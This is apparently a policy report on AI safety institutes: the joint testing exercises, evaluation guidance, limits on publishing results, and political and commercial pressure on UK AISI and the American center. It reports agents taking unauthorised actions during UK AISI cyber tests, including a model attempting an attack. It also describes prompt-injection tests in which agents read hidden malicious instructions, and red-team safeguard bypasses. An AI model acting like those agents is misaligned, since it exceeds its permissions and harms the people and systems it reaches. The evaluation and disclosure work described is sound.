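The third exercise was the largest. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced it in July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as a participant, though the exercise used a version of the Cybench hacking tests from CAISI, the American center. CAISI did attend the Vancouver meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

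Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user openly asked for help with a crime. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. In a third kind, the request was innocent but risky to carry out, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not send real money or emails.

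Human annotators passed 46% of the first agent's attempts on average and 23% of the second's. The first agent's rate ranged from about 33% to 57% across the languages, and the second's from 14% to 35%. Chatbots had done much better in the second exercise, but the results are hard to compare because the models and tasks differed. The pass rate also reflected competence as well as safety, because an agent failed the innocent but risky tasks if it could not use its tools, even if it did nothing dangerous. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the benign tasks.

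Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The Canadian team found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following any instructions in Farsi. The team therefore expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

Translating the tools caused further trouble. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent could not find the contact. Fluent speakers checked the translations, but they could not test every tool.

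Two other AI models judged the same attempts. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. In one task, both failed to classify moving money out of stolen accounts as malicious. The annotators sometimes disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

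UK AISI led the cybersecurity part. Together with the EU's AI Office and Australia, it ran two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench's 40 tasks and on 79 easier ones from a benchmark called InterCode. They first ran the same baseline test, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time:

- Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), solved almost no extra tasks. Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but mostly because it kept repeating itself.
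- Going from five attempts at each task to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty in the score.
- Taking away a tool lowered scores only slightly, because the agents found ways round the loss. Without its Python tool, an agent could run Python from the command line. On InterCode, however, Model E then used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many.
- Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced Model E's success but not Model F's. The exercise's final recommendations name the two models the other way round, which appears to be a mistake.

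The most useful finding was that faults in the tests caused some failures that an institute looking only at scores would have blamed on the models. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. These percentages are rough, because a keyword search can miss faults or flag harmless messages. In one task, the instructions told the agent to read a file called encrypt.txt when the real file was encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed because of it. Another task required a download that the sandbox blocked, and both models failed it every time.

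Some of the other findings may not last. The result on token limits came from two models that were poor at the harder tasks, and Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might make better use of a larger token budget. UK AISI has since published evidence that larger budgets raise success rates in cyber tests.

### The first guide

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. It covers only existing tests that are scored by software. A hypothetical example shows how its four parts fit together. A small firm wants to know whether a model can answer questions about tax law, and it has found a public benchmark with 200 such questions.

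The first part covers objectives and the choice of benchmark. The firm should write down what decision the result will inform and exactly which ability it wants to measure. It should then read some of the questions. Multiple-choice questions may test whether the model remembers tax rules but not whether it gives good advice. The firm should also check that the best models do not already score near the maximum, and that the questions are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. The guide warns that automation can distort this choice by drawing evaluators towards abilities that are easy to mark.

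The second part deals with comparability. If the firm tests two models, it should mark their answers in exactly the same way. It should also use the same prompts if it wants to test how well a particular prompt works, but to measure each model's best performance, it may need to write a separate prompt for each one. On this view, the three scores in the 2024 reading test measured different things.

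The third part covers elicitation. Like UK AISI, the firm should adjust its methods on one set of questions and measure the model on another. Using the guide's starting proportions, it might explore with 4 questions, adjust its methods on 150 and keep 46 for the final test. Holding out questions makes the score fairer but less precise. If the model gets 60% right, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 46 questions and 3.5 with all 200. The guide treats the proportions as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions could use a much smaller share for tuning.

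The last part covers running the test and recording it. The firm should first run a few questions to catch faults, then save every prompt and answer along with the model's version, the settings and the version of the code. It should read some transcripts, especially of failures. It should compare its early results with published ones, because some providers serve a model in a form that performs worse. Such records allowed the three institutes to find the errors in their maths scores in 2024.

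Much of this advice comes from the members' earlier publications, especially the American draft AI 800-2, with additions from British work on elicitation and Singapore's advice on testing applications. The guide leaves out agents, tests of safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results, so it does not address most of the problems that the 2025 exercise exposed. Members plan to give agents particular attention in later guidance.

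### Seoul and the companion papers

The Network completed the guide around the time it met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that industry leaders and civil society organisations gathered with the members, but does not name them or describe what they contributed. It attributes the discussions of tools, agents and future guidance to the members, and there is no public sign that the outside groups helped to decide anything.

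Members also published papers on questions that the San Diego meeting had left open. One of these, according to the AI Security Institute, was how to test a complete AI product and not just the model inside it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy, an error that a general benchmark would probably miss. The institute recommends testing a product as its customers would use it, with the same tools, filters and memory, and checking the steps it takes as well as the outcome. Where no accepted pass mark exists, evaluators can name failures they will not tolerate at all, or compare the product with its previous version or with human staff.

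This advice makes the Network's main task harder, because the more closely a test matches one company's product, the less its result can be compared with anyone else's. The Singaporean institute lists comparability among the problems still to solve.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues that evaluators should be open by default. They should disclose why and how they ran a test, which version and settings they tested, how uncertain the result is, and any ties to the developer. They should withhold dangerous questions, details of working attacks, and a large part of any test that developers might train on. The paper suggests that trusted bodies, including the Network's members, could receive some of the withheld material.

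The French paper covers what evaluators should prioritize when they are short of time, money, computing power or expertise. According to UK AISI's summary, they should first establish who will use the result and which findings would change that person's decision. They should start with light tests, run deeper ones only if the first results give them reason to, and state the limits of their work. The guide does not specify which steps an evaluator with little money should put first, so the paper fills a gap, especially for smaller institutes.

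### Has the coordination become nominal?

A sceptic could say that the Network now coordinates in name only. Its three published joint tests all date from 2024 and 2025, and UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting does not mention a fourth. The United States helped lead the first test but was not listed as a participant in the second or third. The guide is not binding, covers the easiest kind of test, and relies heavily on a document that one member had already drafted.

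The exercises are good evidence against this view. In 2024 three institutes found and removed a difference of more than five points that none of them could have noticed alone. The language tests needed fluent speakers from many countries, and the 2025 exercise exposed faults that a single team could easily have mistaken for weaknesses in the models. The guide's advice on logs, transcripts and prompts addresses problems the members had met in practice.

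The institutes do coordinate on methods, but joint testing seems to have slowed since mid-2025, and it is unclear how much the guide has changed what members do. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) brought the guide to an Australian audience within weeks, but publishing advice doesn't show that members follow it. Stronger evidence would be two members separately testing the same new model and getting results that agree without weeks of joint debugging.

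### Agreements between two countries

Two institutes can also work together directly. The British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together and have since co-written a paper on analysing test logs. Singapore and South Korea jointly tested agents. Britain made agreements with Germany and Australia in 2026.

Britain's agreement with Australia strengthens an existing relationship, because Australia is already a member of the Network. Germany takes part in the Network only through the EU, so its agreement with Britain gives it a direct link to UK AISI that the EU's membership does not provide.

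Two governments that trust each other can more easily share confidential results or staff, and they do not have to wait for eight other members. These advantages matter most for unreleased models, since developers are more likely to accept one or two government testers than ten. Most models in the Network's exercises were open.

Agreements between pairs of countries are a poor way to create a common method. Ten members would need 45 agreements to connect everyone, and each pair could choose different prompts, marking rules and limits. Countries with small institutes might also find few partners. Kenya, for example, has annotated results in the Network's exercises and written tasks for the exercise on agents, but it would have less to offer in a direct exchange of unreleased models.

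## Who decides what the public learns from the tests?

An institute usually writes its own reports, but others can limit what goes into them. Developers can insist on commercial confidentiality, and security agencies can classify results. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told the American center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. UK AISI has even described a serious failure in its own testing, but it often doesn't say which model produced which result.

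### Three grounds for withholding a result

Different people can invoke each of the main reasons for keeping a result from the public:

- Hazardous detail is anything that would help an attacker, such as a working method of getting round a model's protections. The institute can hold this back on its own judgement, and a security agency can classify it. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, notes in a letter to White House officials that the June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the government's cyber assessments with developers and researchers.
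- Commercial confidence covers a developer's secrets, such as how its safeguards work or when it plans to release a model. The developer invokes it, usually through the agreement that gave the institute access.
- Political direction is an instruction from a minister, a department or the White House. The official who gives it does not have to show that any particular finding is dangerous or secret.

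Protecting hazardous details or commercial secrets seldom justifies withholding a whole report. An institute can publish a model's score on a weapons test and keep the questions secret, or describe a weakness once the developer has fixed it. Political orders to withhold information have no similar limit and can cover a whole report. These orders can be proper, because elected officials are accountable for what their agencies publish, but an official can also call a report a security risk because it is inconvenient. Outsiders can't read the withheld text to check, so they can only look at how much the government withholds and for how long.

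American officials held back results before 2026 too. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise that NIST ran with the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but NIST never published the finished report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden.

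A long delay can make a report much less useful. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI, the American center, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. CAISI included R1 in an evaluation it published in September 2025, but by then DeepSeek had released newer models, and CAISI had to test two of those as well.

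### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems released up to October 2025. UK AISI wanted to show general trends, so it combined its results and did not compare named models or developers. Many charts show the best score any model had achieved by a given date. The institute also left out the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

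By 2025, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of cyber tasks they could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. UK AISI also found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested.

The report is much less useful to someone choosing a model. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as another's, although the two were released only six months apart. The report's summary does not name either model, so a bank that uses one of them cannot tell from it whether it has the one with weaker safeguards. Anonymity probably makes developers more willing to give the institute access, but it also spares the developer with the weaker safeguards from pressure to improve them.

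UK AISI does name models in other publications, including its findings on Mythos and on the snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model from Moonshot AI and came out on 23 July, a week after the model. The institutes gave Kimi K3 two tests:

- ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.
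- The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". The text does not name the U.S. models, so readers can't tell from the text which ones Kimi K3 was compared with.

Readers also need to know whether a developer saw the text before release and could change it. For closed models, this may depend on the access agreements, and NIST has announced its own only in summary. Letting a developer correct mistakes in the test settings would make a report more accurate, but letting it delete findings would make the report much less trustworthy. An institute could state in one sentence of each report who read the draft and what they changed.

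Institutes can be blunter about open models because they don't need permission to test them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) quotes the Chinese developer's claim that its model's coding ability was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. Directly below the quote, CAISI says the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software-engineering test.

Some findings on closed models reach the public only through system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, because developers decide what to put in their system cards and an institute may ask them to leave something out.

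### What stopped in Washington?

The American halt was less complete than some reports suggest. The main events of 2026 were:

- 5 May: CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. White House officials had ordered the removal, according to people familiar with the matter.
- 2 June: President Trump signed the order on testing advanced models.
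- 9 June: The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reprints the article.
- 26 June: Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".
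- 17 July: CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2.
- 23 July: CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3.
- 13 August: Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary to justify the removal of the announcement and the block on reports. He wanted answers by 1 September.
- 8 November: AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research.

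AP also dated Congress's first questions to August, but Budd had written seven weeks earlier.

The two July assessments rule out a total ban. CAISI (2026) says it completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, a month after the reported halt, so the report did not predate the halt. The full document is also dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, the day of release, so someone was still editing it that day. This doesn't show whether anyone changed the findings.

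Officials had reportedly said the halt would last until agencies had carried out the order. But both assessments came out before the agencies' deadline of 1 August, and CAISI does not appear to have published another after that date, apart from updating the Kimi K3 page on 12 August. In late November the center's page at NIST still displayed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news. This fits an exemption for Chinese models, or case-by-case permission, better than a pause that ended on schedule. The Kimi K3 results may also have been harder to hold back because UK AISI had them too, through its joint work with CAISI.

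The center kept testing models internally, and NIST published the guidance on AI incidents in October under the center's new name. AP's description is therefore too broad if "research" includes guidance, but it seems right about model assessments since the summer.

Results on propaganda disappeared from CAISI's assessments of Chinese models. NIST's announcement of the September 2025 evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told CAISI to study this and publish as appropriate. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers abilities, security and safeguards but not propaganda or censorship, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber-attacks. Khanna asked whether CAISI would test for propaganda in future.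 The omission may be unrelated to the June instruction, since CAISI may have chosen other priorities.

The public also learned something about American models from these assessments. In the appendix on GLM-5.2, CAISI gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, against 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The public did not get a comparably detailed report devoted to any of the three American models.

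### The security case and its critics

The White House gave the June order broad aims, including stronger cyber defences and protection of American technology from foreign adversaries. A detailed assessment could undermine both, because a hostile government might learn from it which American model was most worth stealing or which safeguard was easiest to defeat. Budd wanted CAISI to publish, but he accepted that theft by adversaries was a real risk and that the National Security Agency had expertise the government needed.

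The administration has said little about why these risks required CAISI to stop publishing. When The Wall Street Journal asked, a spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. The White House didn't respond to AP's specific questions about the center in November.

Some officials gave The Wall Street Journal a less flattering explanation. They said that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The removal of the May announcement slightly supports this view, because the announcement was about agreements and contained no test results that an attacker could use. However, the officials spoke anonymously, and some were on the losing side of the dispute.

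Critics answer that secrecy also harms security. Budd argued that published evaluations help other researchers and warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Congress can use them too. In his letter, Khanna quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and asked what the Commerce Department would do about such models. Members of Congress can also ask about classified results, but the public can't easily follow the exchange.

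Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He wanted officials to explain their decisions publicly. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and the influence of outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. If so, secrecy is harder to defend, because it makes the public rely mostly on that trust.

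CAISI could publish a model's overall results and put the details of a successful attack in a classified annex. Five Democratic senators requested a similar format in August when they asked the administration about its limits on access to advanced models. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they wanted an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

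The July assessments show that CAISI can publish useful results without revealing its private test questions, but they don't settle whether it should publish results on unreleased American models. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 and test it, so CAISI told adversaries little that they couldn't have found out themselves. CAISI could tell them much more by reporting on a closed model before its release, so the case for delaying publication is strongest there. That case weakens once the developer has fixed the problem or put the model on sale.

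The June order could reduce publication even if nobody bans another report. CAISSI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, which it can normally publish unless someone objects. The order created a classified process for cyber tests, whose results stay secret unless someone with authority releases them. If more testing moves into that process, the public will see less by default.

### When the institute's own test went wrong

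UK AISI published an account of the agents that acted without permission during its cyber evaluations in 2026, although it had reasons to keep quiet. The details could have helped an attacker, the episode reflected badly on Anthropic, and it exposed a failure in the institute's precautions. The account included the institute's decision to run the agents with internet access and without the developer's cyber safeguards.

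The institute said how many tests it had run, which is better disclosure than only stating that an incident had occurred. The 19 unauthorised actions took place in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Someone who knew only that there had been 19 actions in 122 runs might have put the share of runs with unauthorised actions at 16%, about twice the true figure.

UK AISI attributed 17 of the actions to Mythos 5, but this figure also needs care because its meaning depends on how many of the 122 runs the model made. If Mythos 5 had made 100 of them, its share of the actions would be close to its share of the runs. If it had made only 20, it would look far more dangerous than the other models.

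Readers of such an account need dates as much as counts, including when staff noticed the problem, stopped the agents, and told the developer and the people affected. For example, if the institute learned of an agent's action only because an outsider complained, both its monitoring and its containment failed. An institute that reports on itself also chooses which incidents to report, so an outside body would need access to the logs to confirm that none were left out.

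### How to read a published result

The Canadian government's paper on disclosure recommends that evaluators disclose settings, uncertainty and ties to the developer by default. The GLM-5.2 assessment shows why settings matter. CAISI measured the American models' abilities with some of their safeguards switched off, then switched those safeguards back on to test how well the models refused harmful requests. A reader who missed this might think the public versions would give as much help with cyber-attacks as the tested ones. CAISI also used a special prompt from Z.ai for the maths tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it.

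A short summary can also leave out what a score measures. CAISI said on the web page announcing the assessment that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models. The full document says the test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. A model that gave detailed but wrong answers would do badly on the test, even though it wouldn't be much use to someone making a weapon.

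ExploitBench gives credit for each stage of an attack, so Kimi K3's score of 32% doesn't mean that it fully exploited a third of the flaws. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Readers need to know the baseline to interpret UK AISI's comparisons between AI and people. In the Trends Report, the best models beat experts with PhDs by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions. That 60% is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the models scored about 61%, not 98%. UK AISI also found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success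 rate with AI would be about 54%, which is less than three times as high.

Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI also point out that the network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company.

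Even two official results for the same model can differ. On 17 July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Six days later, CAISI and UK AISI reported a score of 24% in a joint assessment, without explaining the change. Extra runs or different settings could account for the gap, but outsiders would need the settings and logs from both tests to find out.

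## Can an institute that depends on companies and ministers be independent?

Neither UK AISI nor the American center has much legal protection from the companies it tests or the politicians it answers to. For the American center, there is stronger public evidence of political interference than of companies controlling its work. British ministers could change their institute just as easily, though there is less evidence that they have interfered with its findings.

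### What counts as capture?

Capture occurs when a public body's work bends towards the interests of those it is meant to examine. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, because governments can give firms things they cannot buy in a market, such as a rule that keeps out competitors. A few large firms each gain a lot from such a rule, while millions of customers each lose too little to organise against it.

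Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought people alleged capture too readily, so they set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. By that standard, a friendly relationship or a decision that pleases a company is not in itself capture.

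Institutes cannot license or fine anyone, so they have less to offer a company than Stigler's regulators did, but their findings can still affect competition. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in July 2026 David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, argued that a push to restrict Chinese AI models mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic. He called the two companies a "duopoly" that was trying to eliminate open-source competition, an argument close to Stigler's theory. CAISI published critical assessments of two Chinese models that same month, and the American developers that give it access compete with those models. There is no evidence that CAISI adjusted its results to help those developers, and anyone who doubts its assessment of GLM-5.2 can download the model and test it.

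Companies could influence an institute in four ways, and each would leave different evidence:

- Access that a company can withdraw gives an institute a reason to soften or delay a finding. Outsiders could look for this by comparing drafts of a report, or by checking whether the institute is consistently harsher about open models, which it can test without permission.
- Shared staff may give a former or future employer the benefit of the doubt. To check, outsiders would need to know who worked on each test, where they had worked before and where they went next.
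- Shared money could steer research towards a company's interests. The evidence would be in the scores of rejected proposals and any conditions that funders set.
- Reliance on companies' own accounts of the risks could narrow what an institute looks for. An institute that tested only for dangers that developers had already named would be a warning sign.

The evidence is mixed on whether needing access to models compromises an institute's independence. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first, so losing access is a real risk. But the next month the institute published its investigation into the attack that Mythos 5 had attempted during testing. If it had put regaining Anthropic's goodwill first, it would probably have delayed publication. This is only one case, and the institute would have found it hard to stay silent about an incident it had already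 disclosed.

Both institutes recruit from developers because many of the experts work there. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* reported in April 2024 that Paul Christiano, the American institute's new head of AI safety, had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Neither move shows favouritism, but there is no public list of who handled which company's tests.

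Company money supports some of UK AISI's grants, but the first American dispute over outside money involved a think tank. In December 2023 senior members of both parties on the House science committee wrote to NIST about its new AI safety institute's planned awards to outside organisations. They could find no public notice or competition for the awards. Newsmax's *Lawmakers Alarmed Over Lack of AI Grant Transparency* (2023) relays a Politico report, citing two unnamed people, that the RAND Corporation was among the recipients. Politico also reported that senior RAND staff had contributed extensively to President Biden's executive order on AI. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had decided nothing.

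RAND does not sell AI models, so this would not have been capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, even if the report was right. But it shows how a secret selection process can damage trust before anyone receives money.

OpenAI wants one federal system instead of separate state rules and has also asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support, according to AP. This lobbying is less worrying because only Congress can decide whether the center gets the money.

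None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, partly because the records needed to prove or rule out capture are mostly not public.

### Political control is a different problem

Elected politicians are supposed to direct public bodies, and asking an institute to study cyber-attacks before bias is an ordinary part of a minister's job. Political control threatens independence when officials influence the findings, choose technical staff for their loyalties, or decide what to publish based on whom it would embarrass.

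Both institutes are open to such pressure because neither has its own law defining it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that British ministers set up UK AISI without legislation. They later narrowed its mandate the same way. In the United States, the Commerce Department created the institute after a presidential order, and Transformer notes that Congress has not written the center's responsibilities into law. British ministers or US officials could therefore rename, redirect or close their institute without asking the legislature.

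Each institute also sits in a department that wants the AI industry to grow. According to Transformer, some members of the House science committee have discussed moving the American center out of the Commerce Department because the department's main mission is economic growth.

### A director for four days

Kelly, the American institute's first director, stepped down in February 2025, while the second Trump administration's plans for the institute were still unclear. She wrote on LinkedIn that its future was bright, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*.

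In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead what was by then called CAISI, but replaced him within days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a similar account from the Washington Post, that Burns was forced out after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

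In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) gives a milder version. Her sources said Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when the department picked someone else. An unnamed department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The accounts agree that the department chose Burns and then replaced him, but the reported reason comes from unnamed sources and second-hand reports.

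Concern about Burns would have been legitimate, because he had recently worked for Anthropic, might still have had shares or close friends there, and would have been responsible for testing its models. The usual remedy is to keep such a person out of decisions about that company. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, yet the reports mention no objection to that, and Christiano kept his post despite his own past at OpenAI. The Pentagon was meanwhile in a public dispute with Anthropic and had declared it a supply-chain risk. These facts fit a political motive better than a general rule on conflicts of interest.

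Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took over. Less than two months later, the government made its most dramatic decision yet about a frontier model.

### Why the center had little part in the June decisions

On Thursday 11 June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, worried that people could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. By Friday night the government had imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took both models offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) bases this account largely on unnamed officials and other sources. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

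CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier, according to Transformer, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer found that the center had little influence on the decision. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

CAISI had no legal power and could only advise. Export controls belong to another part of the Commerce Department. The president's order of 2 June had also put other agencies in charge of classified cyber testing, as Budd pointed out later that month. The government then acted in about a day, which left little time for anyone to ask for a careful comparison of models.

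Personal access mattered more than test results. Jassy could telephone Bessent, the treasury secretary. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how Bessent's concerns about Mythos persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who had not usually dealt with AI policy, to help reopen contact with Anthropic. Officials were also angry about Anthropic's attitude. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the answer might be for everyone to feel "safe, secure and happy".

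The decision raised the technical question of whether other models, including open ones, could do what had alarmed Amazon, and CAISI was well placed to answer it. Anthropic argued that they could. Many cybersecurity experts who saw Amazon's findings agreed and thought the government had overreacted, a Wall Street Journal reporter said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. In its own draft guidance, CAISI tells developers to ask this same question of marginal risk. An official comparison could have supported the ban or shown that it would achieve little.

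Less is known about how the government came to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reports only that CAISI was again peripheral to the decision.

In this case, a company influenced the government's view of a risk by going to a cabinet member and bypassing the institute. This complicates the usual worry about capture, because keeping companies away from an institute does little good if their chief executives can appeal directly to decision-makers.

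### An acting head and a new chain of command

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. An unnamed department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). The department's April statement did not describe the appointment as temporary and called Fall the center's "next Director".

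Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as director of NIST three weeks earlier, also became acting director of the center. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but AP reported in November that the center still did not have one.

By then the center's staff may have had new bosses. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises the report, which relied on an unnamed White House official for the plan. An unnamed senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center jointly with him. That would have been around the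 time of Burns's removal, and about two months before Cairncross and others reportedly told the center to stop publishing its assessments.

AP described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two unnamed former officials told AP that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be a later stage of the October plan or a different plan. The two stories rely on different kinds of sources, which makes closer White House supervision more believable, but neither cites a written order.

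An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal transfer. Officially, the center's staff answer to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary. If a White House adviser asks the staff to drop a test, there may be no record of the request, and Congress may not know whom to question.

It can also change without notice. Trump replaced Cairncross in November, and MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Jay Clayton took over temporarily. Clayton is also the director of national intelligence and leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October to coordinate AI policy. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the force's leaders report to Trump and Wiles. If Clayton has also inherited Cairncross's role at the center, some of its staff now answer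 to the director of national intelligence.

Critics of the change told AP that the White House might politicise decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. That would combine political control with something close to capture. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The unnamed White House official similarly told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making.

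The halt on reports supports the first view. The events of June support the second, because good technical work in a distant office had hardly affected the outcome. Both could be right, since a center might gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to tell the public what it found. A larger budget request and new reports on American models, including unflattering ones, would be good signs. If the budget grows but the reports do not return, the critics will have the stronger case.

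### Is the British institute more independent?

UK AISI is close to the centre of government. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, according to Transformer.

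These links probably give the institute much of the influence that the American center lacks. Transformer found that the institute feeds into regulation and works with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. The links also create conflicts of duty. A prime minister who wants AI companies to invest in Britain may not welcome a damaging test result, and Leung has to serve both the prime minister and the institute that produces such results. Someone from an intelligence agency may be used to keeping more secret than a scientific body should.

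Still, UK AISI has kept publishing, including about its own failures, which shows that an institute can work close to political leaders without being silenced. British civil servants also have more protection than Burns did, because the law requires the civil service to recruit on merit and a minister cannot simply dismiss a civil servant for having worked at an unpopular company. But the institute has not yet faced a government determined to suppress its work, so nobody knows how well these protections would hold.

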